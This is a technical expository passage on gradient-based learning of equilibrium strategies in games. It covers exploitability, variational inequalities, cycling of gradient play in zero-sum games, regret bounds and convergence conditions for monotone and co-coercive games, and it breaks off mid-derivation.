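# Gradient-based learning of equilibrium strategies in games, and how it compares with specialised solvers

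## Games, equilibria and the gradient of a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several decision-makers act and each one's result depends on what all of them do. Standard examples are firms setting output, bidders in an auction and poker players. The theory's central prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Researchers look for equilibria in two broad ways. Some design algorithms for a single class of games and exploit its structure. Others use a general method from optimisation, in which every player repeatedly shifts strategy a little in the direction that raises that player's own payoff. This method requires little knowledge of the game, but it is harder to establish how often it reaches an equilibrium, how accurately, and how much computation it takes compared with the specialised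 algorithms. Answering those questions requires some definitions.

### Players, best responses and equilibrium

A game has n players. Player i picks a strategy xᵢ from a set Xᵢ, and the strategies together form a strategy profile x = (x₁, …, xₙ). Player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(x) to each profile. We write x₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i, so uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is i's payoff from playing xᵢ when the others play x₋ᵢ.

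In a simple Cournot model, a textbook account of competition in quantities, two firms sell the same good, have no costs, and choose quantities q₁ and q₂ between 0 and 1. The price is 1 − q₁ − q₂, so firm i earns qᵢ(1 − q₁ − q₂). If firm 2 sells q₂, firm 1 earns most by selling (1 − q₂)/2. That quantity is firm 1's best response, the strategy that maximises a player's payoff while the others' strategies stay fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. Here each firm sells 1/3, since (1 − 1/3)/2 = 1/3, and earns 1/9. An equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the players as a group. Both firms would earn more, 1/8, by selling 1/4 each, but either could then earn still more by switching alone to 3/8.

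Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no equilibrium in single actions, because for any pair of actions at least one player could do better by switching. Game theorists therefore let players use mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies.

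### Measuring how far a profile is from equilibrium

Numerical methods rarely find an exact equilibrium, so we need a looser definition. If all payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a profile is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium when no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone, which means every profile qualifies at ε = 1.

Finding even an approximate equilibrium is hard in general. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. Outside that class the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a family of problems that always have a solution but no known polynomial-time algorithm. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, put the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players at about ε = 0.31, which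 still lets a player miss out on almost a third of the payoff range. For three players it is about 0.5, and as the number of players grows, the known guarantees approach 1, which is worthless. Deng and colleagues also proved that, if a conjecture about the running time of PPAD problems holds, then for any fixed ε below 1 there is some fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee it. These are worst-case results, and the games people care about may be much easier, but nobody should expect one method, gradient-based or otherwise, to solve every game quickly.

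Exploitability condenses the deviation gains into a single number. Take each player's gain from switching to a best response, and average over the players:

Expl(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over yᵢ of uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ]

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this definition and relates it to approximate equilibrium. An ε-approximate equilibrium has exploitability of at most ε. Conversely, in an n-player game, exploitability of at most ε guarantees only that no player can gain more than nε by deviating, because one player may account for all of the total gain.

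Papers define exploitability differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) uses the largest gain of any player instead of the average. For two-player zero-sum games, theorists often report the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' gains and therefore twice the exploitability defined here.

Exploitability is awkward to minimise directly with gradient methods because its definition contains a maximisation, as *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes. The more common approach follows the gradients of the players' own payoffs and uses exploitability only as a measure.

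### Continuous games and the game gradient

A player can follow the gradient of its payoff only if the payoff is differentiable. In a continuous game, the payoffs have continuous first derivatives, and each strategy set is closed, bounded and convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The two-firm game already meets these conditions.

A finite game becomes continuous once players choose probabilities. Write xᵢ(a) for the probability that player i puts on action a. The expected payoff is the payoff of each combination of actions, weighted by its probability:

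uᵢ(x) = Σ uᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) · x₁(a₁) ⋯ xₙ(aₙ)

The probability distributions over a finite set of actions form a convex set, which is a triangle when there are three actions. The expected payoff is smooth and is linear in each player's own probabilities. A player's gradient is therefore the list of expected payoffs of that player's actions against the opponents' current mix, as Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) note in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win pays 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. Rock earns 0 on average, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4, so the gradient is (0, 1/4, −1/4), and a step along it moves probability from scissors to paper.

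The game gradient stacks these individual gradients into one vector:

F(x) = (∇₁u₁(x), …, ∇ₙuₙ(x))

where ∇ᵢ is the derivative with respect to player i's own strategy only. Each component belongs to a different payoff function, so F is in general not the gradient of any single quantity that the players jointly climb. Its derivative, the game Jacobian J(x), records how the slopes change. The diagonal blocks hold the effect of a player's own strategy on that player's slope, and the off-diagonal blocks hold the effect of everyone else's. If J is symmetric, a common function does exist whose gradient is F, and the game is a potential game, as Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Agentic Markets*, explain in their survey of learning dynamics.

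Simultaneous gradient ascent moves all players at once along F. A step may carry a strategy out of its set, for instance to a negative probability, and the projected version brings it back to the nearest permitted point:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + η F(x(t)) ]

Here η is the step size and Π is the projection.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

For a single maximiser in the interior of the permitted set, the slope at the best point is zero. At the edge, the slope may be non-zero so long as it points outwards. The analogous condition for a whole game is

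F(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x

This is a variational inequality. It means that no permitted move away from x* makes an acute angle with the game gradient. If x* lies strictly inside the strategy sets, moves in every direction are permitted, so the condition reduces to F(x*) = 0. The solutions are exactly the fixed points of the projected gradient step, so if repeating that step converges, it converges to a solution.

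Every Nash equilibrium of a continuous game satisfies the inequality. At an equilibrium, player i cannot raise uᵢ by moving slightly from xᵢ* towards any other xᵢ, so the slope of uᵢ in that direction is at most zero. Adding these slopes over the players gives the inequality.

The converse holds under the extra assumption that each payoff is concave in the player's own strategy, meaning that its graph never rises above its tangents. Suppose x* solves the inequality, and let x differ from x* only in player i's part. The inequality then implies that player i's payoff has no upward slope at x* towards xᵢ. A concave function that starts without an upward slope never rises later along the same line, so player i gains nothing by deviating. Mertikopoulos and Zhou state the result for the slightly wider class of pseudo-concave payoffs. Finite games with mixed strategies always meet the concavity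 condition, because each payoff is linear in the player's own strategy. For these games, solving the variational inequality is equivalent to finding a Nash equilibrium.

Without concavity, a game may have no equilibrium, and the inequality may hold at a point that is not an equilibrium. *Agentic Markets* gives a game with no equilibrium, in which two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and receive payoffs sin(2π(y − x)) and −sin(2π(y − x)). Whatever one player chooses, the other has a reply that earns 1. The payoffs sum to zero, so both players cannot earn 1 at once, and at least one can always do better by changing their choice. Yet at x = 1/4 and y = 1/2 both slopes vanish and the inequality holds, with the first player's payoff at its maximum and the second's at its minimum. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust equilibria in continuous games*, stress that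 in non-concave games the inequality does not guarantee even a local equilibrium, where no player gains from a small deviation. So when a gradient method converges in such a game, one still has to check the best responses to know whether it has found an equilibrium.

### Two firms climbing to equilibrium

In the two-firm game the gradient is

F(q) = (1 − 2q₁ − q₂, 1 − q₁ − 2q₂)

Each payoff is concave in the firm's own quantity (its second derivative is −2), so the point where F = 0, namely (1/3, 1/3), is the equilibrium. If both firms start at zero and use a step size of 0.1, their quantities stay equal. When both sell q, each slope is 1 − 3q, which is three times the distance from q to 1/3, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7.

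| Step | Quantity of each firm | Distance from 1/3 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.233 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.170 | 0.163 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.277 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.324 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |

Exploitability here equals (1 − 3q)²/4, so it shrinks with the square of the distance to equilibrium and falls by about half at every step. This quadratic relationship is typical of smooth payoffs near an equilibrium inside the strategy sets, so small mistakes in strategy there add very little exploitability.

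The eigenvalues of the Jacobian determine how fast the firms converge. Its rows are (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), so the eigenvalues are −3 and −1. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the error the two firms share by 0.7, which corresponds to the eigenvalue −3. Any difference between their errors shrinks only by a factor of 0.9, so convergence takes longer when the firms start with unequal errors. Because the matrix is also symmetric, both firms are in effect climbing the gradient of a single function, though that function is not their total profit. In games without such a function, the same procedure can circle an equilibrium without ever reaching it.

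The step size matters even in a game this well-behaved. Starting from (0, 0), a step size of 1/3 reaches the equilibrium in one update. A step size of 0.7 moves both firms to 0.7, where the slope is −1.1. The next update would take them below zero, so the projection returns them to 0, and they alternate between the two points forever.

### Regret and fictitious play

Many equilibrium algorithms come from the study of repeated decisions, where the standard measure of performance is regret. A player's regret after T rounds is the total payoff the best fixed strategy would have earned, minus the total payoff the player got. An algorithm has no regret if its regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows, whatever the opponents do. For concave payoffs, common gradient-type methods keep regret to the order of √T.

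In two-player zero-sum games, if both players run a no-regret algorithm, the averages of their strategies over all T rounds approach an equilibrium. When the two players' regrets are added, the payoffs they earned cancel, because one player's are the negative of the other's. The remainder, divided by T, is the duality gap of the averaged profile. The exploitability of that profile is half this gap, or the mean of the players' per-round regrets, so it falls at least as fast as 1/√T if regret grows like √T. This guarantee does not cover the last iterate, the profile that the players hold at the final step, which may behave quite differently. It also does not extend to general games, where no-regret play leads only to the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This is a much looser notion of equilibrium and, as Bichler and colleagues warn in *Agentic Markets*, can include dominated strategies,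 which a player could replace with something better whatever the others do.

In fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, at every step each player chooses a best response to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Julia Robinson proved the same year that these frequencies converge to the set of equilibria in two-player zero-sum games. Convergence can be very slow. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the duality gap after t steps shrinks only like t^(−1/k).

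### What gets compared, and by which yardsticks

A first-order method uses only payoffs and their first derivatives. Projected gradient ascent is first-order, but an algorithm that adjusts its updates using the game Jacobian is not, because the Jacobian contains second derivatives. Fictitious play on a finite game is also first-order, since the best response is the action with the largest entry in the player's own gradient. The derivatives can be estimates. A player who sees only a realised payoff can try a randomly perturbed strategy and estimate the slope from the result. Lotidis and colleagues show that a smaller perturbation makes this estimate less biased but can make its magnitude larger. Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning also estimate slopes from sampled play.

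A specialised solver exploits the structure of one class of games. In 1961, William Vickrey showed that symmetry between the bidders in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the bid, turns the equilibrium conditions into an ordinary differential equation with a closed-form solution. The structure of zero-sum matrix games similarly allows linear programming to find their equilibria. For sequential games with hidden information, such as poker, counterfactual regret minimisation breaks a game's regret into a separate piece for each situation that a player can distinguish.

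Exploitability is the most general measure for comparing the two kinds of method because it does not require a known solution. It does require a best response for every player, which takes substantial computation in a large game. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) wrote routines that compute exploitability exactly for five games with millions of distinguishable situations, in under two minutes on ordinary hardware. Researchers had usually relied instead on tests in much smaller games and on head-to-head matches. Match results are hard to interpret because strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

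Where theory supplies the equilibrium, researchers can also measure the distance to it. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) does this for auctions in which each bidder knows only their own valuation. The relevant solution is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for players with private information. The paper reports both the payoff a bidder loses by using the computed strategy against equilibrium opponents and the root-mean-square difference between computed and equilibrium bids. Closeness to equilibrium is the more demanding test. In one of the paper's auctions, a solver's bids were far from equilibrium for low valuations, but this had little effect on the payoff. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) proves for its class of games that exploitability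 is at most a constant times the distance to equilibrium. For games in general, there is no such bound on the distance in terms of exploitability.

Running times are hard to compare without knowing the hardware. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner ran their experiments on a laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, whereas an earlier neural-network method for the same auctions relied on massively parallel graphics processors. The computation needed for tuning is the easiest to overlook. Step sizes and regularisation strengths (how hard an added term pulls a strategy towards a reference such as uniform play) can determine whether a method works, and a badly tuned baseline makes the method it is compared with look better than it is. Rudolph and colleagues used more than 345,000 processor hours on 7,000 training runs, covering 350 combinations of settings, to compare seven learning algorithms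 on their five games.

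## Why players who follow their own gradients can circle an equilibrium

In the two-firm game, each firm's slope falls as its own quantity rises, which pulls a firm back when it overshoots. Zero-sum games in mixed strategies have no such pull, because each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy, so their slope depends only on the opponent's strategy. Two players who each follow such a slope can circle the equilibrium indefinitely.

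### Maximising and minimising xy

The smallest example has two players who each choose a real number. The first picks x to maximise the product xy, and the second picks y to minimise it. The first player wants x to have the same sign as y, and the second wants y to have the opposite sign from x. Only at (0, 0) does neither gain by moving, so this is the only equilibrium. The game gradient is

F(x, y) = (y, −x)

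which is always at right angles to the line joining (x, y) to the equilibrium. Following it brings the players no closer.

Suppose first that both players adjust continuously, with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², then changes at the rate 2xy − 2xy = 0, so (x, y) circles (0, 0) forever. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are i and −i, which are purely imaginary and so only rotate the players around the equilibrium. In the example with the two firms, the eigenvalues were −3 and −1, and their negative real parts made the firms converge.

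Finite steps make matters worse. If both players move at once with step size η, the new squared distance is

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

because the cross terms cancel. Each step follows the tangent to the circle, and a tangent leads outside. The distance grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step, so from (1, 0) with η = 0.1 it is about 1.64 after 100 steps. A smaller step size only slows the spiral. One full turn takes about 2π/η steps and multiplies the distance by about e^(πη), which is 1.37 for η = 0.1 and 1.03 for η = 0.01. Shrinking the steps over time does not help either, since every step still multiplies the distance by more than 1.

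The outcome changes if the players take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new number: x′ = x + ηy, then y′ = y − ηx′. These steps leave the quantity x² + y² + ηxy unchanged. To see this, note that the second update gives y′ + ηx′ = y and the first gives x′ − ηy = x. Therefore

x′² + y′² + ηx′y′ = x′² + y′(y′ + ηx′) = x′² + y′y
= x′² + (y − ηx′)y = x′(x′ − ηy) + y² = x′x + y² = x² + y² + ηxy

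For any η below 2, the points that share a value of this quantity form an ellipse, and the players stay on it. With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), their distance from equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version, in which x and y are vectors and a matrix links them. It also shows that alternating steps preserve volume, so a cloud of starting points changes shape but keeps its size, whereas simultaneous steps inflate it. Because the paths are bounded and volume is constant, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often, and so does not converge to the equilibrium.

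The two kinds of path also have different averages. The table gives distances from equilibrium for η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0).

| Steps | Simultaneous, last iterate | Simultaneous, average | Alternating, last iterate | Alternating, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.64 | 0.26 | 1.02 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 145 | 1.44 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Averaging cancels points on opposite sides of the equilibrium, but with simultaneous steps the spiral eventually grows faster than this cancellation can offset. In *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) proved that the average diverges in this game under simultaneous steps, while under alternating steps its distance from the equilibrium shrinks like 1/t after t steps.

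### Matching pennies

Games rarely involve numbers that can grow without limit, and probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the players show heads with probabilities p and q, the first player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Setting x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 gives xy again, but x and y must now lie between −1 and 1. The equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

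Much of the theory concerns an update called multiplicative weights. At each step a player multiplies the probability of every action by e^(η × that action's expected payoff), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Multiplicative weights belongs to a family called follow-the-regularised-leader, in which a player picks the strategy that maximises total past payoff minus a penalty. An entropy penalty gives multiplicative weights, while a squared-length penalty gives a form of projected gradient ascent that adds up all past gradients and projects the total, instead of projecting after each step.

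In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017), Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied the whole family in continuous time, where there is no step size. They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, one that gives every action positive probability, almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. The proof again combines a conserved quantity with constant volume, here in the space of accumulated payoff differences. For multiplicative weights in matching pennies, the conserved quantity is p(1 − p)q(1 − q). If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and then cycle among the rest. They settle down only when the game has a unique equilibrium and it is in pure strategies. Each player's regret per unit of time falls like 1/t even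 when play cycles, so low regret does not show that play is settling.

In discrete time the players drift outwards, as they did in the xy game. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous multiplicative weights moves away from interior equilibria and towards the boundary, where some action's probability is zero. The result holds even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, explains that a weaker form of the result extends to other members of the family. Rules that can put zero probability on an action, such as the projected gradient version, come arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often but need not converge to it.

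Cheung independently proved the drift for multiplicative weights with constant step sizes up to 1/4, when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The proof tracks the quantity that stays constant in continuous time and shows that each discrete step moves it in the same direction. In matching pennies, p(1 − p)q(1 − q) therefore falls to zero from any start except the equilibrium. However, the players do not settle at the boundary. If the interior equilibrium is the only one and the step size is small enough, at least two of the probabilities repeatedly fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that play is also pushed to extremes in almost all zero-sum games, though classical rock-paper-scissors fails one of its assumptions.

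The paths are also hard to predict. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, measured how simultaneous multiplicative weights changes the volume of a small set of starting points in the space of accumulated payoffs. In matching pennies, their formula gives a growth factor per step of

1 + 16η² p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

This is 1 + η² at the equilibrium, as in the xy game, and it approaches 1 at the boundary. As long as play stays away from the boundary, the volume grows exponentially, so some starting points that were almost identical end up far apart, which is chaos in the sense of Lyapunov. A tiny initial difference doubles in on the order of 1/η² steps. The theorem requires a small constant step size, at most 1/512 when each player has two actions, and smaller still to cover play near the boundary. Cheung and Piliouras also showed that, with steps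 shrinking like 1/√t, every neighbourhood contains starting points from which play eventually comes close to the boundary.

### Why the average still approaches equilibrium

None of this contradicts the classical guarantee for zero-sum games, which concerns the average of the strategies. Let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff, where x and y are now mixed strategies, and let the players use (x₁, y₁), …, (x_T, y_T). Their regrets are

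R₁ = max over x of Σₜ u(x, yₜ) − Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ)

R₂ = Σₜ u(xₜ, yₜ) − min over y of Σₜ u(xₜ, y)

Adding them cancels the payoffs the players actually received. Because u is linear in each strategy, Σₜ u(x, yₜ) equals T·u(x, ȳ), where ȳ is the average of the yₜ, and the same holds for the average x̄ of the xₜ. Dividing by T gives

(R₁ + R₂)/T = max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged profile, as subtracting and adding u(x̄, ȳ) shows:

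[max over x of u(x, ȳ) − u(x̄, ȳ)] + [u(x̄, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)]

Neither player's gain can be negative, so each is at most (R₁ + R₂)/T. If both players' regrets per round go to zero, so do both gains, and the averaged profile approaches the set of equilibria.

It remains to show that gradient players have low regret. For projected gradient ascent, let gₜ be a player's gradient at step t and x any fixed strategy. Projection never increases the distance to a permitted point, so

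‖xₜ₊₁ − x‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x‖² − 2η gₜ·(x − xₜ) + η²‖gₜ‖²

The product gₜ·(x − xₜ) is exactly what the player lost in round t by not playing x. Summing over T rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where D is the largest distance between two strategies and G the largest gradient. The second term adds up the same η² errors that drive the spiral in the xy game. Choosing η = D/(G√T) balances the two terms and bounds regret by DG√T. In matching pennies, measured in x and y, D is 2 and G is 1. After 10,000 rounds with η = 0.02, each player's regret per round is at most 0.02, and so is the exploitability of the averaged profile.

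With a fixed step size, this bound on regret per round levels off at ηG²/2 as T grows, so it guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. Cheung notes the same limitation in the standard analysis of multiplicative weights. The bound can overstate regret, since Bailey and colleagues cite a proof that regret grows only like √T in small bounded zero-sum games even with a fixed step size.

Average strategies converge faster when players update in turn rather than simultaneously. In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan and Iyengar (2025) proved that with a small constant step size, the average of alternating gradient steps approaches equilibrium at a rate of 1/T over T steps in games with an interior equilibrium. Their numerical worst-case analysis suggests that simultaneous steps cannot converge faster than 1/√T. In *Logarithmic Regret for Alternating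 Mirror Descent*, Nan and Kroer (2026) proved that under alternating multiplicative weights the players' summed regret grows only like log T, even when the equilibria lie on the boundary. This gives a duality gap of order (log T)/T, but the step size must be of order 1/log T, which requires choosing T in advance.

### What low regret gives in other games

The derivation relied on the payoffs cancelling, which happens only when they sum to a constant. In other games, low regret describes the joint record of play, which is the fraction of rounds in which each combination of actions occurred. If no player has regret, no player could have gained by playing one fixed action throughout while the others' record stayed the same. A probability distribution over action combinations with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Linear programming can find one efficiently, as Bichler and colleagues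 note, but the set of these equilibria is often very large.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example in which players have no regret even though they use only dominated strategies. Two players each choose A or B and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each action also has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, that counts as the same choice for matching but lowers its user's payoff by, say, 0.1. A⁻ is then strictly worse than A whatever the opponent does, and B⁻ is strictly worse than B. Suppose the players coordinate on (A⁻, A⁻) in half the rounds and on (B⁻, B⁻) in the other half. Each earns 0.9 per round. Always playing A, or always playing B, would match only half the time and earn 0.5 per round, so neither player has any regret, although each could earn 0.1 more in every round by playing A instead of A⁻ and B instead of B⁻.

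Regret measures only the gain from one fixed replacement for the whole record, so it misses the profitable change here, which is to play A whenever you would have played A⁻ and B whenever you would have played B⁻. A correlated equilibrium, the stricter concept, also rules out gains from conditional changes like this one.

Particular algorithms can do better than the general guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showed that a broad class of no-regret rules eliminates strictly dominated actions in two-player games, but these rules need not reach a Nash equilibrium. In Lloyd Shapley's three-action game, the players' average strategies either converge to the unique equilibrium or keep circling a hexagon, so even average strategies may not converge. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (Ahunbay and Bichler, 2025) derives extra conditions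 that the outcomes of projected gradient ascent satisfy. In a model of price competition with a finite set of prices, only Nash equilibria meet these conditions, provided that at least two firms share the lowest marginal cost and profits are suitably concave. This helps explain why gradient learning often finds a Nash equilibrium in games with many coarse correlated equilibria.

### Averaging neural networks

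When a strategy is a short list of probabilities, keeping a running average takes almost no memory or computation. A neural network's strategy is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters does not generally produce the average strategy, which is the one the guarantee applies to. For example, suppose a single parameter θ gives heads with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The values θ = 0 and θ = 4 give probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98, which average 0.74, but the average parameter θ = 2 gives 0.88.

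Hidden units can make the mismatch much larger. For example, a network that computes max(0, s) − max(0, −s) outputs its input s. Swapping its two hidden units reorders the weights without changing the output. But averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

One exact remedy for two players is to save a copy of the network at every step and pick one at random before each game. This reproduces the average strategy but requires storing thousands of networks. Another is to train a second network to imitate the average, which adds computation and approximation error. Averaging the parameters can also work in practice. Gidel and colleagues tried it on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and Cheung and Piliouras say it is effective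 across many architectures but does not necessarily lead to convergence. However, these networks' objectives are not convex in the parameters, so the derivation above gives no guarantee for the averaged parameters. The alternative to averaging is to correct the update rule so that the last iterate converges.

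## Which games plain gradient ascent solves, and which no such method can

In the two-firm game, the last iterate converges without averaging. This is because the game gradient at every profile makes an acute angle with the direction of the equilibrium, whereas in the xy game the angle is always a right angle. The main convergence conditions for plain gradient ascent are inequalities that separate these two cases.

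### Monotone, co-coercive and potential games

The slope of a concave function of one variable never rises from left to right. Monotonicity extends this property to games. A game is monotone if

(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ 0 for all profiles x and y

The game is strictly monotone if equality holds only when x = y, and strongly monotone if the left-hand side is at most −μ‖x − y‖² for some constant μ > 0. When the payoffs have second derivatives, one can check these conditions on the symmetric part of the Jacobian, (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. The game is monotone if, at every profile, this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and strongly monotone if all its eigenvalues are at most −μ.

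The two-firm game has eigenvalues −3 and −1, so it is strongly monotone with μ = 1. In the xy game, the players' effects on each other's slopes cancel, so the symmetric part is zero and the game is monotone but not strictly monotone. The same cancellation occurs in every two-player zero-sum game in mixed strategies.

Co-coercive games lie between strongly monotone and merely monotone ones. Chandak, Tamizholi and Bambos (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games*, define them by the inequality

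(F(x) − F(y)) · (x − y) ≤ −λ‖F(x) − F(y)‖²

for some λ > 0. In one of their examples, two players have payoffs −x₁²/2 − x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2 − x₁x₂. Both slopes equal −(x₁ + x₂), so every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. The gradient does not change along this line, so the game is not strongly monotone. Gradient ascent still works. Each step multiplies x₁ + x₂ by 1 − 2η and leaves x₁ − x₂ unchanged, so for η below 1 the players converge to the equilibrium nearest their starting point.

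In a potential game, F is the gradient of a single function Φ. For the two firms, Φ = q₁ + q₂ − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂. If Φ is concave, the game is monotone, and if the gradient of Φ also changes at a bounded rate, the game is co-coercive. If Φ is not concave, the game need not be monotone. For instance, if both players earn xy, then F = (y, x), and the monotonicity inequality fails between (0, 0) and (1, 1).

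The Minty condition is weaker than monotonicity because it compares each profile only with one fixed equilibrium x*:

F(x) · (x − x*) ≤ 0 for every profile x

Mertikopoulos and Zhou call x* globally variationally stable if, in addition, equality holds only at x*. Their example of a stable equilibrium in a non-monotone game works even with a single player, who picks x between 0 and 1 and earns 1 − √(1 + x). The slope of this payoff is negative everywhere, so gradient ascent always moves x towards the maximum at 0. But the slope rises from −0.50 to −0.35 as x goes from 0 to 1, and in a monotone single-player game it can never rise.

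| Class | Small example | Does plain gradient ascent converge? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly monotone | Two-firm game | Yes, at a linear rate |
| Co-coercive | Both slopes equal −(x₁ + x₂) | Yes |
| Potential | Both players earn xy | Yes if Φ is concave and smooth; otherwise it may miss some equilibria |
| Merely monotone | xy game | Not always |
| Minty condition only | One player earning 1 − √(1 + x) | Yes in this example, but not always |

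The "yes" entries assume small enough steps and a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some constant L. Under that assumption every strongly monotone game is co-coercive, with λ = μ/L². Every co-coercive game is monotone, and every monotone game that has an equilibrium satisfies the Minty condition, since

F(x) · (x − x*) ≤ F(x*) · (x − x*) ≤ 0

by monotonicity and then by the variational inequality. Potential games cut across this ordering.

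In 1965 J. Ben Rosen proved that a strictly monotone game on closed, bounded and convex strategy sets has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness follows from the variational inequality. If x* and y* are both equilibria, then F(x*) · (y* − x*) ≤ 0 and F(y*) · (x* − y*) ≤ 0. Adding the two gives (F(x*) − F(y*)) · (x* − y*) ≥ 0. Under strict monotonicity, this holds only if x* = y*.

Economic models can lose strict monotonicity when players differ. Suppose each unit that firm i sells lowers the market price by bᵢ. Mertikopoulos and Zhou show that this game passes the eigenvalue test if bᵢ is the same for all firms but can fail it otherwise. With two firms, it fails once one firm's bᵢ is about 14 times the other's.

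### Rates of convergence without noise

In a strongly monotone game with a Lipschitz gradient, the linear rate follows from a few lines of algebra. The equilibrium x* is a fixed point of the projected step, and projection never moves two points further apart, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x* + η(F(xₜ) − F(x*))‖²
= ‖xₜ − x*‖² + 2η(F(xₜ) − F(x*)) · (xₜ − x*) + η²‖F(xₜ) − F(x*)‖²
≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²L²) ‖xₜ − x*‖²

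The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever η < 2μ/L², so the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, which is called "linear" convergence. The factor is smallest at η = μ/L², where it equals 1 − μ²/L². For the two firms μ = 1 and L = 3, so at η = 1/9 the bound guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance about every 39 steps, though the firms actually need about 20.

The bound is exact for a damped version of the xy game, in which the players' payoffs are xy − μx²/2 and −xy − μy²/2. With μ = 0.1, the players' strategies spiral inwards if the step size η is below about 0.198 and outwards if it is above. Even with the best step size, reducing the distance to the equilibrium tenfold takes about 460 steps. A little concavity therefore stops the cycling if the step size is small enough, but convergence is slow when rotation dominates.

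In *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues prove a local version of this result, which needs the inequality to hold only in a ball around the equilibrium. They also show that letting players use different step sizes can change which equilibrium the players reach.

For co-coercive games without constraints, a similar expansion gives

‖xₜ₊₁ − x*‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − x*‖² − η(2λ − η)‖F(xₜ)‖²

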